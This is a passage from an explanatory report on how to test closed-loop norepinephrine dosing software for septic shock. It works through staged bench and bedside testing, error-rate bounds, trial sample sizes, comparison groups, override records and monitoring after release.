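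The slower pace of supervised use can distort the results. A controller designed to correct the dose every few seconds may overshoot if a nurse acts on its suggestions every 15 minutes. Developers have to tune the advisory version for the longer interval, so its performance is only indirect evidence about the automatic version.

In the next stage, the software prepares each pump command and the nurse approves it. This can reveal commands that go to the wrong pump, use the wrong drug concentration or misplace a decimal point. At one command every 15 minutes per patient, the software would prepare 9,600 commands for 50 patients treated for two days. If none of them were wrong and errors were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 3,200.

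That would be far too high for a fast loop. At one update every two seconds, as in Sasaki and colleagues' experiments in dogs, the same error rate would produce about 13 wrong commands a day. Nurses cannot approve enough commands to rule out that rate, so engineers would have to send many millions of commands through the real pump connection in bench tests.

### Bounded control and the count of harmful events

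The first patients on automatic control should be those coming off norepinephrine, after a doctor has checked the heart and looked for bleeding. The loop could first run for a few hours with an investigator at the bedside, then for a whole shift, and later until the drug stops. It would work within a dose range and a limit on how fast the dose can change, and doctors would still decide on fluids.

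Counting harm is difficult because roughly a third of patients with septic shock die under ordinary care, so a study of 300 patients can't realistically be free of serious events. Researchers can instead count only the serious events that the loop caused, such as a prolonged fall in blood pressure after it wrongly reduced the dose. An independent committee should decide which events qualify, using the device's log and definitions written before the study.

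Suppose the true rate of such events is p. The chance of seeing none in n patients is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 300, the chance of seeing no events is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An event-free study of that size would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were much above 1%. The highest plausible rate after an event-free study is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Patients with no event caused by the loop | Highest plausible rate |
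|---|---|
| 19, the automatic group in the septic shock trial | 15% |
| 105, all automatic groups in the six trials | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows show the most that those numbers of patients could establish. They assume that no patient was harmed, which may not hold for the actual trials. A single event among 300 patients would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%. With one event, ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 4,700 patients instead of 3,000.

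Hours of use also matter. If 300 patients each spent 48 hours on the loop, the study would cover 14,400 hours. Even if no events occurred, the true rate could still be one every 4,800 hours. At that rate, an intensive care unit running ten loops continuously would average one event every 20 days.

The study also needs a rule for stopping early. One possibility, not taken from a source, is to pause after any serious event caused by the loop and restart only when engineers have found and corrected the cause. Three such events in the first 50 patients would end the study. If the true rate were 1% per patient, the chance of three or more events among 50 patients would be about 1.4%.

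### How many patients the decisive trial needs

The number of patients depends on how large a difference the trial must detect. For deaths, a standard formula gives the number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, known as its power. For a fall from 30% to 27%:

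n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1971) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,550

A two-group trial would therefore need about 7,100 patients, seven times as many as ARISE FLUIDS. If one in ten patients assigned to the loop stayed on manual control, the expected difference would shrink from 3 points to 2.7, and the trial would need about 8,800 patients.

| What the trial should establish | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 30% to 27% | 3,550 |
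| Deaths fall from 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| Deaths rise by less than 3 points | 3,660 |
| Deaths rise by less than 5 points | 1,320 |

The last two rows are for a loop meant to save staff time without harming patients, and they assume that true mortality is 30% in both groups. Showing that the loop is at most slightly worse takes about as many patients as showing that it is slightly better.

Including patients whom the treatment cannot affect makes a trial less efficient. Peltan and colleagues designed VASSPR to detect a difference of 5.4 points in 2,050 patients, but expected only 1,445 to need enough vasopressor for the threshold to matter. The difference among those 1,445 would have to be about 7.7 points to produce 5.4 points overall. A trial of a weaning loop should therefore enrol only patients stable enough to use it.

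Using routine records would help make a large trial affordable. VASSPR takes most of its data from the hospitals' electronic records and its data on deaths partly from state and national registers. Even so, at its planned pace of 2,050 patients in 16 months, its 13 hospitals would need more than four and a half years to enrol 7,100.

### What to compare and what to record

The decisive trial needs three groups:

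- patients on the loop;
- patients whose nurses follow the same protocol by hand, with the same target and the same rules for changing the dose;
- patients who receive the hospital's usual care.

Comparing the loop with the manual protocol isolates the effect of automation, while comparing it with usual care shows what a hospital would gain by buying the device. The septic shock trial by Merouani and colleagues had no manual-protocol group, so it could not isolate the effect of automation.

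Experience with automatic ventilation shows why a comparison group that follows a protocol matters. According to NEJM Clinician, an earlier meta-analysis found shorter ventilation with automatic systems, but most of its studies were small or took place in units with variable practices. Sinnige and colleagues compared automatic ventilation with care that followed a protocol and found no clear benefit.

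A third group of 3,550 would bring the total to 10,650, before any allowance for multiple comparisons. Researchers could reduce that total by comparing the loop with the manual protocol first, and adding a usual-care group only if the loop did at least as well.

Whole units could rotate through the methods, as in VASSPR. This is simpler than running three methods side by side on one ward, but nurses who have watched the loop may imitate it after their unit switches to another method, which would make the methods look more alike. Patients still in hospital when the unit switches should stay in their original group for the analysis.

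Deaths by 90 days would be a better main outcome than time in the target range or time on norepinephrine, because the software directly controls the dose that determines both of those times. The trial should also measure kidney failure, heart rhythm disturbances, poor blood flow to the fingers or gut, total fluid, and the minutes that nurses spend on the pump and its alarms. For a loop, it is particularly important to measure how long staff take to recognise a bleed or a failing heart while the pressure looks normal.

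Researchers should name important subgroups before the trial and predict the direction of any difference. An average can hide poor performance in one group, as it did for the complex cases that Sivaraman and colleagues studied. Patients with weak hearts, irregular heart rhythms or very high norepinephrine doses are obvious candidates. But a subgroup that made up a fifth of a 7,100-patient trial would have about 710 patients in each arm, enough to detect a mortality difference of about 7 percentage points. Smaller harm could go unnoticed, so finding no subgroup difference would be only weak evidence of safety.

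Every override needs a record of the time, the dose before and after, and the reason. If nurses switch off the loop whenever a patient deteriorates, an analysis of only the hours on automatic control will leave out the worst hours and make the loop look safer than it is. The main analysis should keep every patient in their assigned group and include the hours after an override. A separate analysis can test whether overrides prevented harm or interrupted good control.

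An independent safety board should review the results while the trial runs. VASSPR's board examines safety every six months. It also formally checked effectiveness once, using data from the first eight months, under a rule that stops a trial early only for a very large difference. A loop trial would also need a rule that every site switches to manual control after a dangerous software fault and stays there until the developers have explained the fault.

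The software must stay locked during the trial, with no changes to its gains, limits or learned values. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, guidelines for the protocols and reports of AI trials, ask researchers to specify the software's inputs, its place in the workflow, how it handles errors and how updates take place. If a safety correction is unavoidable, the researchers should record the date and analyse the versions separately. If 300 patients used the first version and 20 used the second, all without serious harm, the data on the second version alone would still be consistent with a serious harm rate of up to 14%.

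### Updates and monitoring after release

Testing must continue after release, because manufacturers change software and hospitals replace equipment. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for specified future changes. The plan would have to state what evidence each change needs. The following allocation is an inference from the risks at each stage.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
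|---|---|
| Alarm wording or screen layout | Simulated use by nurses |
| A different pump or monitor | Bench faults, silent evaluation and confirmed changes |
| New gains or wider dose limits | Simulation, bench faults and bounded control |
| A retrained dosing policy | Every step from the audit, with a new trial if its doses differ much |
| Automatic fluid | Every step, including a new randomised trial |

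A policy that kept learning after release would be especially hard to test, because it would keep changing during the study. Retraining also becomes less reliable once the software influences most doses, because new records mainly show the results of its own dosing and contain fewer alternatives to learn from.

Zhao recommends monitoring the software's actions, patient outcomes, overrides and data quality, and reviewing the software or returning to the previous version if these change substantially. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice.

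A single hospital could not detect rare harm. If it treated 200 patients a year with the loop and one in 1,000 suffered serious harm, it would see about one case every five years, and staff might blame bad luck. If 50 such hospitals shared their logs, they would see about ten cases a year, enough to reveal a common cause. A condition of sale could require them to share.

Monitoring can reveal a faulty pump connection, but it is much worse at showing whether the loop saves lives, because patients, staff and other treatments change at the same time. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* therefore favours randomisation where it is feasible. Hospitals that already planned to install the loop could draw lots for their starting dates, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group.

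### Whether the loop faces a harder test than a nurse

Nurses did not have to pass a trial of 7,100 patients before they titrated norepinephrine, and regulators rarely require one for AI products. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. If a hospital's manual control is poor, delaying a better method also harms patients, although incident reports will not record that harm.

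This objection is persuasive against requiring proof of better survival, because a weaning loop could be worth having even if it didn't improve survival. But it is fair to require fault testing, because a software error can affect patients in every hospital that installs the same version, while a nurse's error usually affects one patient.

For weaning, a reasonable compromise would be a bounded study of 300 patients, followed by a randomised trial with about 1,320 per group. The trial would have to show a real saving in staff time and rule out a rise in mortality of five percentage points or more. That margin is uncomfortably wide, and although the committee's count of loop-caused events would be a tighter check on obvious faults, it could miss a bleed that staff found two hours late because the blood pressure looked steady. Regulators might reasonably insist on the three-point margin and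 the larger trial. The case for the smaller trial is much weaker in the first hours of shock, or for automatic fluid, because the loop could hide or worsen the problem that doctors most need to find.

The case for less demanding tests is strongest where staff are scarce. If one nurse looks after six patients in shock, the alternative to a loop may be a pump that nobody adjusts for an hour, and even a mediocre controller could improve on that. But with so few staff, nobody may come when the transducer slips, and the hospital may also have few arterial lines or spare pumps. Such hospitals could accept a smaller proven benefit, but they would need a safer fallback and a loop that can run longer without staff attention.

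Evidence from well-staffed hospitals may not transfer to understaffed ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite a trial in Africa in which aggressive fluid treatment for sepsis was associated with worse breathing and more deaths, and note that the ability to monitor patients can change the balance of risk and benefit. Researchers should therefore test a loop intended for understaffed hospitals in those hospitals. If the loop's benefit is larger where staff are short, the trial can enroll fewer patients. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 34% would take about 1,010 patients per group, less than a third of the number needed to detect a fall from 30% to 27%.
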